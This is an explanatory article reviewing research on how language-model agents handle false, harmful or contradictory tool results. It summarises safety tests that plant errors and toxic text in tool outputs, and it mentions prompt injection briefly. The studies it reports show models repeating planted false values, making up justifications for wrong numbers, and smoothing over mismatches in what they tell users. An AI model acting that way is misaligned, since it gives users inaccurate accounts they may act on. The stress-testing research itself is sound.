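# How language models handle harmful or false results from their tools

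## What can go wrong with a tool's result?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to produce more text. On its own it can use only what it learned in training, so developers connect it to tools such as web search, calculators, databases, file readers and other models. The word "tool" used to mean a fixed function with a predictable output. Sun, Min and colleagues note in *Tools Fail* (2024) that it now also covers trained components such as translators and object detectors, which make mistakes even with perfect input. The tool result is whatever the tool sends back to the model. The model writes its answer from that result, which may be false, unsafe to pass on, or in conflict with what the model could have answered without the tool.

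### From question to answer

A shop owner asks an assistant, "What was our revenue in September?" The figure isn't in any public text the model could have been trained on, so the shop's developer has given the model a description of a tool that takes a month and returns the total revenue for that month.

The model writes a structured request, which the shop's software runs against the sales database. According to *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the request holds an identifier, the name of the tool and an input (here, the month). The software gets 48,200 dollars and adds that figure to the conversation under the same identifier, and the model continues from there: "Your revenue in September was 48,200 dollars." Some tools run on the model provider's side instead. Anthropic explains that their results go straight into the response without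 passing through the developer's software.

Longer tasks repeat this cycle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a test of assistants for online commerce, sum up what each round adds in one update rule:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$. The model picks an action $a_t$, such as a tool call, based on the user's question, the history and the list of tools. The call produces a result $o_t$, and $\oplus$ appends the action and its result to the history. The rule is the same whether or not $o_t$ is true, so a wrong revenue figure enters the history just as a right one would and becomes part of the input to every later step. If the owner also wants new stock ordered in proportion to sales, the order will be wrong too.

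### Four faults

An explicit error is a failure reported in the tool's result. In Anthropic's example, a weather service is down, and the developer's software returns the text of the connection error with an error flag set. The model may then call the tool again or tell the user what happened. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), an experiment that injects faults into tool calls, uses three explicit errors: a timeout, a tool that has disappeared, and a call that fails as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. These errors require different responses, but each gives the model a message that names the failure.

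A silent error is a well-formed result that is wrong but carries no warning. For example, the shop's tool returns 84,200 when the true total is 48,200. Zhang and colleagues trace such errors to changes in data, in a tool's code or in its deployed version after developers have built the assistant. Their example is a viewer who mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update gives too much weight to the word "blockchain", the profile tool now returns it as the viewer's interest instead of "local sports". The new label has the right format and could be correct for another viewer.

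Silent errors take many forms. Kraishan shifts a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. *RITE* adds a neighbouring category, a category that is too broad or too narrow, a similar but different entity, and a value that used to be correct. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their test, because an assistant can recognise one only with dated evidence that it does not have. This suggests a limit on what anyone can ask of a model, because for some silent errors nothing in the conversation separates the wrong value from the right one. In other cases the conversation does contain a clue, as in Kraishan's examples of a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a stock symbol that belongs to a different company from the one in the question.

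Researchers define "silent" failures differently. Zhang and colleagues count an impossible or plainly out-of-range value as an explicit failure. Sun and colleagues built a broken calculator that can return −25 for (2 + 3) × 5, and they call this failure silent because it produces no error message. The broader definition seems better, since software that only checks for error messages would miss the −25. But a test that includes such obvious errors is probably easier than one that excludes them, which makes detection rates hard to compare across studies.

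A harmful result contains abusive, dangerous or otherwise unsafe text. Suppose the sales record includes an order note in which a customer threatens a member of staff. The revenue figure and the tool's copy of the note may both be correct. Harm and falsehood are separate properties, so a check for accuracy would miss the threat.

A result can also contradict itself, as when the summary line gives 48,200 for September but the daily figures add up to 51,900. Or it can contradict what the model can answer from training without a tool, which papers call parametric knowledge. This is a tool-memory conflict. For example, the revenue tool might report a daily average "over the 31 days of September", when the model can answer without a tool that September has 30. This is a silent error too, but the conflict gives the model a chance of catching it. A tool-memory conflict doesn't prove the tool wrong,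 since training data ages and people use search tools partly to get newer facts.

*ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of safety tests, introduced the labels "harmful feedback" and "error conflicts" for faults of this sort, where "feedback" means what a tool returns. It divides tool use into an input stage (the user's request), an execution stage (the choice of tool) and an output stage (what the tool returns and what the model writes from it), with two scenarios in each. Harmful feedback and error conflicts are the two output scenarios, and the models tested passed most of both on to the user.

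To test harmful feedback, Ye and colleagues inserted 55 harmful texts into the results of 18 tools. Fifteen came from an existing collection of toxic strings and forty from detailed replies to malicious requests. The texts include hate speech and malware, but also two legal opinions and one piece of financial advice. In one case the user asks for three random sentences, and one of the sentences the tool returns is about getting away with murder. In another the user asks for a word-for-word account of a file, and the file describes how to cause an explosion. The researchers count an answer as unsafe if the model fails to identify the harmful content and reproduces or summarises it. By that standard a faithful copy of the file fails, even though the user asked for one. Whether it should fail is debatable, and the random sentences are a more convincing test.

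The error-conflict set consists of 55 cases written by hand and involving 19 tools. In some cases, the tool gives a false answer to a common-sense question. For example, a search tool names the Lena as the "mother river" of Russia, a title that normally belongs to the Volga. In others, the tool returns data that contradict themselves, such as a table with two values of a stock's moving average for the same day. A model needs knowledge of Russia to catch the wrong river but only has to compare two lines to catch the duplicate date, so a single failure rate over the whole set doesn't show which ability was missing.

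A tool's result can mislead a model by stating something false. It can also contain instructions planted for the model to obey (a prompt injection), which can do damage even if every fact in the result is true.

### When an error matters

For false results, Sun and colleagues offer a general account of where errors come from. Write $o$ for the tool's result and $o^*$ for the true one, and let $d$ measure the distance between them. The result depends on the input $i$ that the model gave the tool, on the context $c$ (details of the task, the tool's documentation, earlier results) and on the tool $t$ itself. Each has an ideal version, marked with a star, and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

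$$d(i, i^*) < \epsilon_i \;\land\; d(c, c^*) < \epsilon_c \;\land\; d(t, t^*) < \epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o, o^*) < \epsilon$$

A tool's result is good enough if the input, context and tool are each accurate enough. In the shop example, the input is wrong if the model requests August instead of September. This is the model's mistake, and the database may still return an accurate figure for August. The context is incomplete if nobody has mentioned that the owner means revenue after tax. The tool is faulty if its code counts refunded orders as sales. Malformed input, such as "15 x 58" where the calculator requires "15 * 58", typically triggers an error message, but well-formed input with the wrong content may not.

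The paper's text presents the three conditions as necessary and sufficient, while its formula presents them only as sufficient. The formula is safer, because a request for August would still give the right number if the two months happened to bring in the same amount.

Not every deviation deserves attention. Sun and colleagues define the threshold $\epsilon$ by its effect on the task:

$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s(\hat{y} \mid o) < s(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

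Here $\hat{y}$ is the final answer and $s$ is its score. Once the error exceeds the threshold, the task goes worse than it would have with the true result. For example, a household robot's object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple. That ruins a task that involves the tomato, while a mistake about bread on the same counter does little harm.

In *RITE*, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of their 167 wrong values would change the business result, and it judged that 146 would. The rest included cases like an average watch time of 77 seconds in place of 64, where both figures clear a 60-second cutoff and lead to the same decision. The researchers had picked the 167 values for their importance to the task, so the share of everyday errors that would change the result could well be lower.

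The threshold therefore depends on the task, not the tool. The difference between 48,200 and 48,900 dollars doesn't matter to an owner checking whether September beat a target of 40,000 dollars, but it does matter to one filling in a tax return. The threshold also depends on what the score counts. Kraishan measures success by the final state of the assistant's environment, meaning the files, bookings and accounts it has worked on. A wrong number that the assistant only reports to the user changes none of these, so it does not lower the score, even though the user may act on it.

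The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it compares $o$ with $o^*$ and the model has only $o$. The model has to estimate the size of the error from indirect signs. Sun and colleagues list several: a low confidence score from the tool, disagreement between two tools, a mismatch between different kinds of input such as image and text, or different results when the same tool runs again. None of these signs appears when a tool is confidently and consistently wrong and there is no second source to compare it with.

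### What a model can do about it

A model that receives a faulty result can repeat it, correct it, check it, withhold it or report the problem. For the shop, the options look like this:

| Response | Explicit error: the tool rejects the request | Silent error: 84,200 instead of 48,200 | Harmful result: a threat in an order note | Conflict: two totals for September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Pastes the error text as the answer | States 84,200 as fact | Quotes the threat in a sales summary | Gives one total as if it were the only one |
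| Correct | Fixes the date format and calls again | Replaces the figure with the sum of the orders | Rewords the note without the abuse | Uses the total that the orders support |
| Check | Looks up the format the tool accepts | Queries a second record of sales | Looks at the original order | Adds up the daily figures again |
| Withhold | Gives no revenue figure | Gives no revenue figure | Leaves the note out | Gives neither total |
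| Report | Tells the owner that the request failed | Tells the owner that the figure looks too high | Warns the owner about the threat | Shows both totals and where each comes from |

Researchers use several terms for how a model responds to a tool's result. Adoption means that the final answer follows a wrong result. Detection means that the model treats the result as a problem, in its reasoning or in its text, and disclosure means that it tells the user. Recovery means that the model reaches the right answer or end state despite the fault. Overreliance means following a result that the model should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting a sound one.

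A model can recover from a bad result without disclosing it. It might replace 84,200 with the correct total and say nothing, and the owner would never learn that the sales tool is broken. It might also disclose the problem without recovering, by saying that it could not get a reliable figure. If a model withholds the text of the threatening note and says nothing, it keeps the threat out of its answer but leaves the staff unaware of it. For a related reason, Kraishan measures noticing, changing course and recovering separately. An assistant that never noticed the problem needs a different remedy from one that noticed it but found no way around it.

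Sun and colleagues divide handling a tool error into three steps. The model must first detect the error and judge whether it is serious. It must then work out which tool was involved and whether the fault lies in the input, the context or the tool itself. Finally, it must plan a recovery. It can refine the call by rewriting the input or adding context, or it can replace the result by improving the tool's output (for example, by combining several runs) or by switching to another tool or a person. They say an explicit error signal can make all three steps unnecessary. That is true when the error message identifies a wrong date format, for example. But if the model learns only that the weather service is unavailable, it has detected the error and must still decide whether to wait, retry or look elsewhere.

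A model can easily skip working out where a fault lies, and getting it wrong can have serious consequences. If the database is missing the last two days of September, rewording the request won't bring them back. Calling the same tool again, perhaps the most obvious check, helps only if the fault is temporary. The faults in both recent experiments are temporary. In *RITE*, repeating the recorded call returns the true value, and Kraishan's faults occur once and then stop. If the fault were lasting, the tool would return 84,200 again, and the model could mistake the repetition for confirmation. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest independent sources, substitute tools or a human check.

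## How often do models repeat false tool results?

In tests, models repeat false tool results anywhere from a few percent to over 90% of the time, depending on the model, the tool and how well the false value fits the question. Researchers usually put a false value into a tool's result and check whether it appears in the model's final answer. They were doing this by 2024 with small sets of questions. Tests from 2026 cover more models and more kinds of tool, and one team has also compared giving models a bad tool with giving them no tool.

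### Two early experiments

In an early test, Ye and colleagues ran the 55 error-conflict cases from *ToolSword* on nine models and judged the outputs by hand. On average, 96.23% of the outputs were unsafe, meaning that the model passed on the false or contradictory data. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, failed every case. People failed 29.09% of the same cases.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered every question correctly without the planted errors, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap. People got only 70.91% right with or without the errors, so the errors seem not to have affected their overall score, while the two GPT models went from a perfect score to zero. The model with the lowest failure rate (73.33%) was ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1, which could answer only 13.33% of the questions by itself. Ye and colleagues say it often failed to operate the tool properly, so its lower failure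 rate is not a sign of caution.

The false facts and the self-contradictory data in the set call for different responses. A model that knows the right fact should correct the tool. But if a tool returns several petrol prices for New York on the same day, general knowledge can't show which is right, so the model should report the contradiction. None of the models did this. Most gave one or more of the conflicting values as the answer, and they tended to pick the entries listed first. Ye and colleagues attribute this tendency to how models represent the order of a text, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Because a model can't resolve the contradictions from its own knowledge, the comparison with what it can answer alone makes sense only for the false facts. For the contradictory cases, the baseline was a tool result without the contradiction.

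Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because the right answer never changes and a model can recalculate it. To test models with a broken calculator, Sun and colleagues generated 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations (addition, subtraction or multiplication). They showed five models each equation with a wrong result, which they made by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign.

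The correct answer to 9 × (20 + 7) is 243. Flipping the sign gives −243, which can't be right because every number in the equation is positive. Adding a digit might give 2043, but 9 × 27 is less than 10 × 30, so anything over 300 is wrong. Replacing the middle digit might give 293, which is under 300 and ends in 3, as it should, since 9 × 7 is 63. A model that checks only the sign, size and last digit would accept 293, and would have to do the multiplication to catch the error.

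With the broken calculator, accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best level the models reached without a tool. With the plainest prompt, which didn't warn that the tool might be wrong, Command-R got 16% of the equations right, GPT-3.5 23%, Command-R+ 57%, GPT-4 76% and Gemini 1.5 84%. All three kinds of error caused large drops, except that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 handled flipped signs well. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

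The experiment's design may have pushed the models towards copying. The researchers pasted the calculator's output into the prompt, so the models never called the calculator themselves. The prompt also told the model to refer to that output, which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to use the number.

### Fourteen models and three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents, meaning that each model chose its own tool calls and could make several before answering. The tools were a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task) and a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes.

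The web search test used 418 factual questions, such as who the German chancellor is. The agents wrote their own queries and got back up to five real search results each time. Before the agent saw these, another model rewrote them so that they supported a false answer. Each question had three false answers, which the researchers used in separate runs:

- a plausible value, which was once correct or is easy to confuse with the right one (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor)
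- the correct answer to an unrelated question ("11")
- an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave") or an absurd number (the year 54543 instead of 1971)

The researchers also excluded any result that still contained the right answer, so an agent would never see a source that contradicted the false one, however many times it searched.

In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three named documents from a pool of 45 scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document, but not the document itself. In one version of the test, a false claim replaced one of the summary's main claims. For example, the false claim in the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, was that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. In the other version, the summary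 kept its true claims but also included a false one.

For the code executor, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The program ran correctly, but the researchers then changed every number in its output:

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

Here $o$ is the true output and $o'$ is what the agent sees. $p$ sets the size of the error, $d$ makes the output larger (+1) or smaller (−1), and $s$ keeps its sign (+1) or flips it (−1). If the true output is 200 and $p$ is 25, the agent sees 250, 160, −250 or −160. In the milder condition, $p$ lies between 1 and 100, drawn so that half the values fall below 10. In the severe condition, it lies between 101 and 10,000.

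The change stayed the same throughout the problem, so rerunning the code produced the same wrong number. An agent could still have caught the error by running a test whose answer it knew. For example, with $p$ at 25 and no change of sign or direction, a program that prints 1 would have returned 1.25.

Besides the adoption rate, Yang and colleagues report an override rate, which is the adoption rate for only those questions that the model answers correctly without a tool, in at least two of three attempts. An agent that can't answer a question has little choice but to rely on its tool, so the override rate is the better measure of overreliance. The averages over the 14 models are:

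| Tool | What was wrong with the result | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible false value | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
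| Code executor | Number off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Number off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Being able to answer a question without the tool made models only about 12 points less likely to adopt a plausible false search result. All 14 models could say on their own that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey that had gone to space earlier but never orbited.

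No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the milder errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible false search results. GPT-5.4 nano had the highest rates for both, at 60.4% and 83.4%, even though it solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate for plausible false search results, at 41.1%. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones, but not with every tool. The two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false search results when they reasoned at length before answering (the larger model's rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7%).

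The sub-agent override rate is based on few cases, with a 95% interval from 14.9% to 40.7%, because on average the models gave the right claim about a document only 28.8% of the time without help. This was partly because a third of the documents appeared after the models' training had ended. The code figures count every run, including any in which an agent ignored the instruction to use the executor and did the sum itself, so some of the low rates for code may come from agents that never saw a wrong number.

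The 14 models were mostly small or mid-sized, so Yang and colleagues also tested four larger ones on the plausible search errors, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates were 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and the intervals are too wide to rank the four models (13.6% to 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate). Still, the results make it unlikely that only small models have this problem.

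Another language model classified each search answer by whether it had adopted the false value. Its labels matched those of human readers on 197 of 200 answers. The three errors were all adoptions it had missed, so the search rates are, if anything, slightly too low.

### What makes a false result convincing

Agents repeated invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as correct answers to other questions, which they repeated in about one run in eight. Whether a result is the kind of answer the question calls for seems to matter more than whether it is real. For example, when a question asks for the name of a chancellor, the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a possible answer, but "11", the correct answer to another question, does not.

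Whether agents adopted a wrong number depended more on its sign than on the size of the error. Adoption fell only from 35.5% when errors were at most a factor of two to 24.5% when they were up to a hundredfold. Agents adopted about half of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, even on problems they could solve alone. The average is lower because half of the wrong numbers had the wrong sign, and agents rejected those more often.

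Models adopted false results least often for facts that never change and most often for facts that change quickly. They also adopted them more often for papers published after their training than for older ones. This is roughly what a sensible reader would do, since there is more reason to trust a search engine about this month's news than about long-settled facts. But the override rate for search stayed above one half even for facts that never change.

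Yang and colleagues then tested six of the models with the same false content presented as the result of a tool call, as something the user had supplied, or as background text under a heading. The presentation made little difference for search results and summaries, although adoption of search content rose from 75.4% to 82.7% when it appeared as background text. But in arithmetic, the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when these came from the code executor, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied them and 3.8% when they appeared as background text.

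One possible explanation is that a model still does the sum itself when it finds a number in its prompt, but treats the sum as done when it has just run a program. The experiment can't confirm this, because its three versions also differed in whether the agent had a tool and in how the conversation ran. But it suggests that pasting a tool's output into the prompt, as the broken-calculator test did, can give very different results from having the model call the tool.

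Models also adopted false tool results on harder tasks. On questions that require several linked facts, three models adopted 58.9% of the false search results, with an override rate of 47.3%. On arithmetic word problems, the adoption rate was 21.5%.

The most striking figure comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents. The agents didn't see the document, only a sub-agent's report on it, and they followed the report's false claim in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was 91.9%. I would not read this as the worst case of overreliance, though, because

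 the agents had nothing else to go on. Without the report they got 40.3% of the questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that only guessed would still get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of the questions (10 chances in 64), so some of the "overridden" answers were probably lucky guesses.

Errors also add up when a task needs more than one tool. In another test, six models had to look up a fact about a book, match it to a number in a table and then do a calculation. They solved over 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, but only between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false ones, depending on whether the fact came from a web search or a sub-agent.

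A model that repeats a false result may still have noticed a problem with it. In some runs, the agent questioned the result in its reasoning but repeated it in its answer anyway.

### When a bad tool is worse than no tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *RITE*, tested whether an agent does worse with a bad tool than with no information at all. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, they kept the agent's prompt, available actions and eight-step limit the same and changed only what its tool calls returned. The calls returned accurate evidence in one condition, misleading evidence in another, and no evidence about the question in a third.

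The third condition matters most because the agent goes through the same steps but has to answer from its own knowledge. Taking the tools away would also change the prompt and the way the agent works, and either could affect the score.

Their main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The score is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

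$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of words in the agent's answer that appear in the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the agent's. If the correct answer is "Olaf Scholz" and the agent writes "Chancellor Olaf Scholz", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

The model Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 with no search results and 44.8 with accurate ones. When the search returned shuffled results, meaning paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent had asked for, the model scored 4.7, which is 17.6 points lower than with no results.

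That doesn't mean an agent should give up a tool that sometimes fails. Suppose the tool works on a share $q$ of questions and misleads the agent throughout on the rest. Write $C$ for the score with accurate results, $N$ for the score with none and $W$ for the score with misleading ones. Using the tool pays if

$$qC + (1-q)W > N, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{N - W}{C - W}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B this comes to 17.6 / 40.1, or 44%. The last column of the table applies the same sum to the other results.

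| Task and model | Accurate results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Fact checking, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
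| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

On HotpotQA, models that could answer more questions by themselves needed a more reliable tool for it to be worth using. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost nothing alone, so a bad tool result would rarely replace a correct answer. GPT-4o could answer about half the questions alone, and a search tool would have to work on about four questions in five to be worth using. This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell good results from bad. An agent that could would do better with any tool.

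A low F1 score also doesn't show why an agent failed. The shuffled paragraphs came from ordinary pages about other subjects and didn't put forward one particular false answer. An agent could score near zero because it believed them, ran out of steps, or said it had found no answer. So the drop from 22.3 to 4.7 measures the harm done by misleading results, but it isn't an adoption rate like those in *Agents' Overreliance*. The calculator test comes closer to measuring adoption because the tool returned specific wrong numbers, usually about 10% off. But it covered only 100 problems and one model, and Zhang and colleagues call it a pilot.

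The researchers also varied how misleading the search results were. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 when the search could return only pages on related topics that lacked the answer, still well below its score with no results. It scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, close to the 44.8 it reached with accurate results throughout. The damage seems to come mainly from repeated misleading results. In another comparison in the same paper, however, corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total harm to Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o was much less sensitive to a single bad result. The effect of one early error may depend on what the wrong text contains and whether the agent searches again.

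A poor search engine doesn't explain the pattern. When the search engine could return exactly the right pages, the score with accurate results rose to 54.9, while the scores with no results and with shuffled results hardly changed. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2024. *Agents' Overreliance* includes newer models but doesn't compare them in this way.

### Planted errors and natural ones

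Planting errors in tool results is a good way to find out what a model does after it receives a false result. The researcher knows the right answer, every model faces the same error, and any difference from the run with correct results must come from the planted error.

These experiments don't measure how often tools return false results. The share of answers that a tool makes wrong is roughly the share of its results that are false, multiplied by the rate at which agents adopt false results. For example, if a hypothetical 2% of search results supported a plausible falsehood and agents adopted 68% of them, about 1.4% of answers would be wrong for this reason.

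Natural errors may also be easier or harder to resist than planted ones. In the web search test, every altered result either supported the falsehood or didn't contradict it. On the real web, an agent will often find a page that contradicts the error, which should make it easier to catch. But real sources are probably wrong most often about obscure or recent matters, where a model has no answer of its own. A test that spreads planted errors evenly across its questions would then underestimate how often models adopt natural ones.

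The code executor test is the least realistic of the three, because real executors rarely multiply every number by 1.25. When a real executor returns a wrong number, it is usually because the agent wrote the wrong program. An agent that misunderstood the problem when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when checking the output.

There is little evidence on natural errors, but *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The paper is mainly about how agents that answer questions about images can skip unnecessary calls to tools that read text, detect objects or estimate depth. To measure each call's effect, the researchers had the agent choose an answer just before and just after it. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The 9.9% isn't the rate at which agents adopted false results, because even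 an accurate result can distract an agent.

To identify tool errors, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and used a language model that can read images to compare each tool result with the picture. The model classified 802 of the results as checkable. In 309 of these, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 cases (13.9%).

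That is much lower than most of the override rates for planted errors, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Planted errors bear directly on the question, whereas a tool's own mistake may be irrelevant to it, such as misreading a sign in the background, and so give the agent no reason to change its answer. The same researchers also ran a planted test, in which a line of text reported that a detector had found no sign of an object that was plainly in the picture. The agent's average probability of saying that the object was visible was 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the text confirmed that the object was there.

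The 13.9% figure is also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues ran the annotation twice, the two runs disagreed on 35% of the calls about whether the result could be checked or was correct. They treat the figure as a rough estimate. Planted errors don't require this judgment, because the researchers know which value they changed.

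## Do models notice errors that no message announces?

Models notice about nine in ten errors that come with an error message, but probably fewer than half of those that don't. Adoption rates can't show whether a model noticed an error, because a model that repeats a false result may still have questioned it. Kraishan's fault-injection experiment comes closer to measuring noticing, by recording what agents wrote right after a fault, what they did next and the state in which they left their environment.

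### Three loud faults and a quiet one

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Each task runs in a simulated environment, such as a file system, a trading account or the controls of a car. The user makes a request, the agent calls tools until it is ready to reply, and the user makes the next request. The median task has five requests, and an agent could make at most 15 tool calls.

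Every task ran in five versions: with a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, a corrupted value, or no fault. Each fault affected a single call, usually early in the task.

The six models are an instruct model and a reasoning model from each of three families, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The instruct models answer directly, while the reasoning models first write out a deliberation. Each model ran every version twice, which gives 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials repeated the Claude ones with an added instruction to check each result, but the instruction didn't change detection. Claude models therefore account for half of the 1,920 total trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

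Another language model measured detection by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model was not told whether there had been a fault. In trials without a fault, it read a call from the middle of the task.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
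| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Timeout message | 379 | 91.6% | 88.0–94.5% |
| Missing-tool message | 273 | 91.2% | 86.5–95.2% |
| Unknown-parameter message | 284 | 91.2% | 86.3–95.4% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors at an average rate of 91.3%. The rates were similar for all three, even though each error calls for a different response, which suggests that agents react mainly to the error message itself. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and corrupted values, because both occurred at the same median step.

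### Why 58.8% is not the share that noticed the error

Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool returned a correct result. Kraishan excluded trials from this figure if the environment itself produced an error, such as a failed login. The reports could be false alarms by the agent or misreadings by the judging model. Both can also happen in the corrupted trials, where an agent might object to something other than the corrupted value and still be counted as detecting a problem.

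A rough correction is possible. Let $d$ be the share of agents that really noticed the fault and $b$ the share that would have reported a problem anyway. If the two are independent, the observed rate $p$ is

$$p = d + (1-d)\,b, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

With $p = 0.588$ and $b = 0.268$, $d$ is 0.44 for corrupted values. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. The correction barely changes the result for explicit errors, but it lowers the result for corrupted values from over half to under half. The independence assumption may be wrong, and both intervals are wide because there were only 24 tasks.

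Some of the corrupted values probably showed no sign of error, such as a plausible account balance that the agent saw only once. Even a very careful agent would then fall short of 100%.

The 58.8% could also be too low, because the judging model judged only from the agent's words. An agent that noticed the problem and said nothing counts as not noticing, as does one that became suspicious several steps later. The labels are also imperfect. Kraishan hand-coded 100 trials without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69.

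An earlier version of the coding had a separate label for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away. Kappa for that version was only 0.47, so Kraishan merged the labels. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often agents explain away anomalies they notice.

### Noticing is not recovering

Kraishan counts a trial as recovered if every field of the environment ends up as it did when the same model did the same task without a fault. This keeps a model's general weakness at a task from counting as a failure to recover. But agents vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate was clearly below that baseline only after a missing tool, at 39.9%. It was 60.4% after a corrupted value, 59.6% after a timeout and 59.2% after a renamed parameter.

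Agents often missed corrupted values, but these did little damage to end states. One reason is that the fault changed only what the agent read. The environment stayed as a normal call would have left it, and the next call returned true values again.

An agent could therefore tell a user that a trading account holds 13,000 dollars instead of 10,000, and the trial would still count as recovered. The end state would differ only if the agent acted on the wrong balance, for example by using it to decide how many shares to buy. Kraishan also found that some agents smoothed over the mismatch between a wrong value and what the conversation had already established. The experiment didn't score whether the final reports were true, so there is no figure for how many were wrong.

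The result for missing tools is harder to explain. Kraishan attributes the drop to agents being unable to recover a lost tool by retrying. But according to the description of the method, each fault occurs once and later calls behave normally, so a second attempt should have worked. If that is right, many agents failed because they relied on an error message that was no longer true.

Agents that noticed a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, and agents that didn't recovered in 55.7%. But this comparison mixes different faults, so it can't show whether noticing helps. Agents often missed corrupted values, which rarely affected the end state, and nearly always noticed missing tools, which often did. Among trials with the same fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent had noticed. Adjusting for the model as well lowered the ratio to 1.29, which could be due to chance.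 Some models may be better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

### Does more reasoning help?

The reasoning models noticed fewer faults than the instruct models they were paired with, but changed their next action more often. The table shows the difference in percentage points (reasoning model minus instruct model) for trials with a fault.

| Family | Noticed | Changed next action | Recovered |
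|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All three | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The overall difference in recovery is small enough to be due to chance. The other two overall differences are statistically significant for these six models, but they depend heavily on Qwen3, the only family with a clear difference in both. Claude's lower detection rate is significant in one analysis but not in another. The DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. Three pairs of models, one with a technical fault, can't establish how reasoning models behave in general.

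Kraishan's measure of detection may also undercount the errors that reasoning models notice. A reasoning model could notice a wrong value and decide what to do about it before replying, then never mention the problem in its reply. It would score low on noticing and high on changing its next action, which is the pattern in the table.

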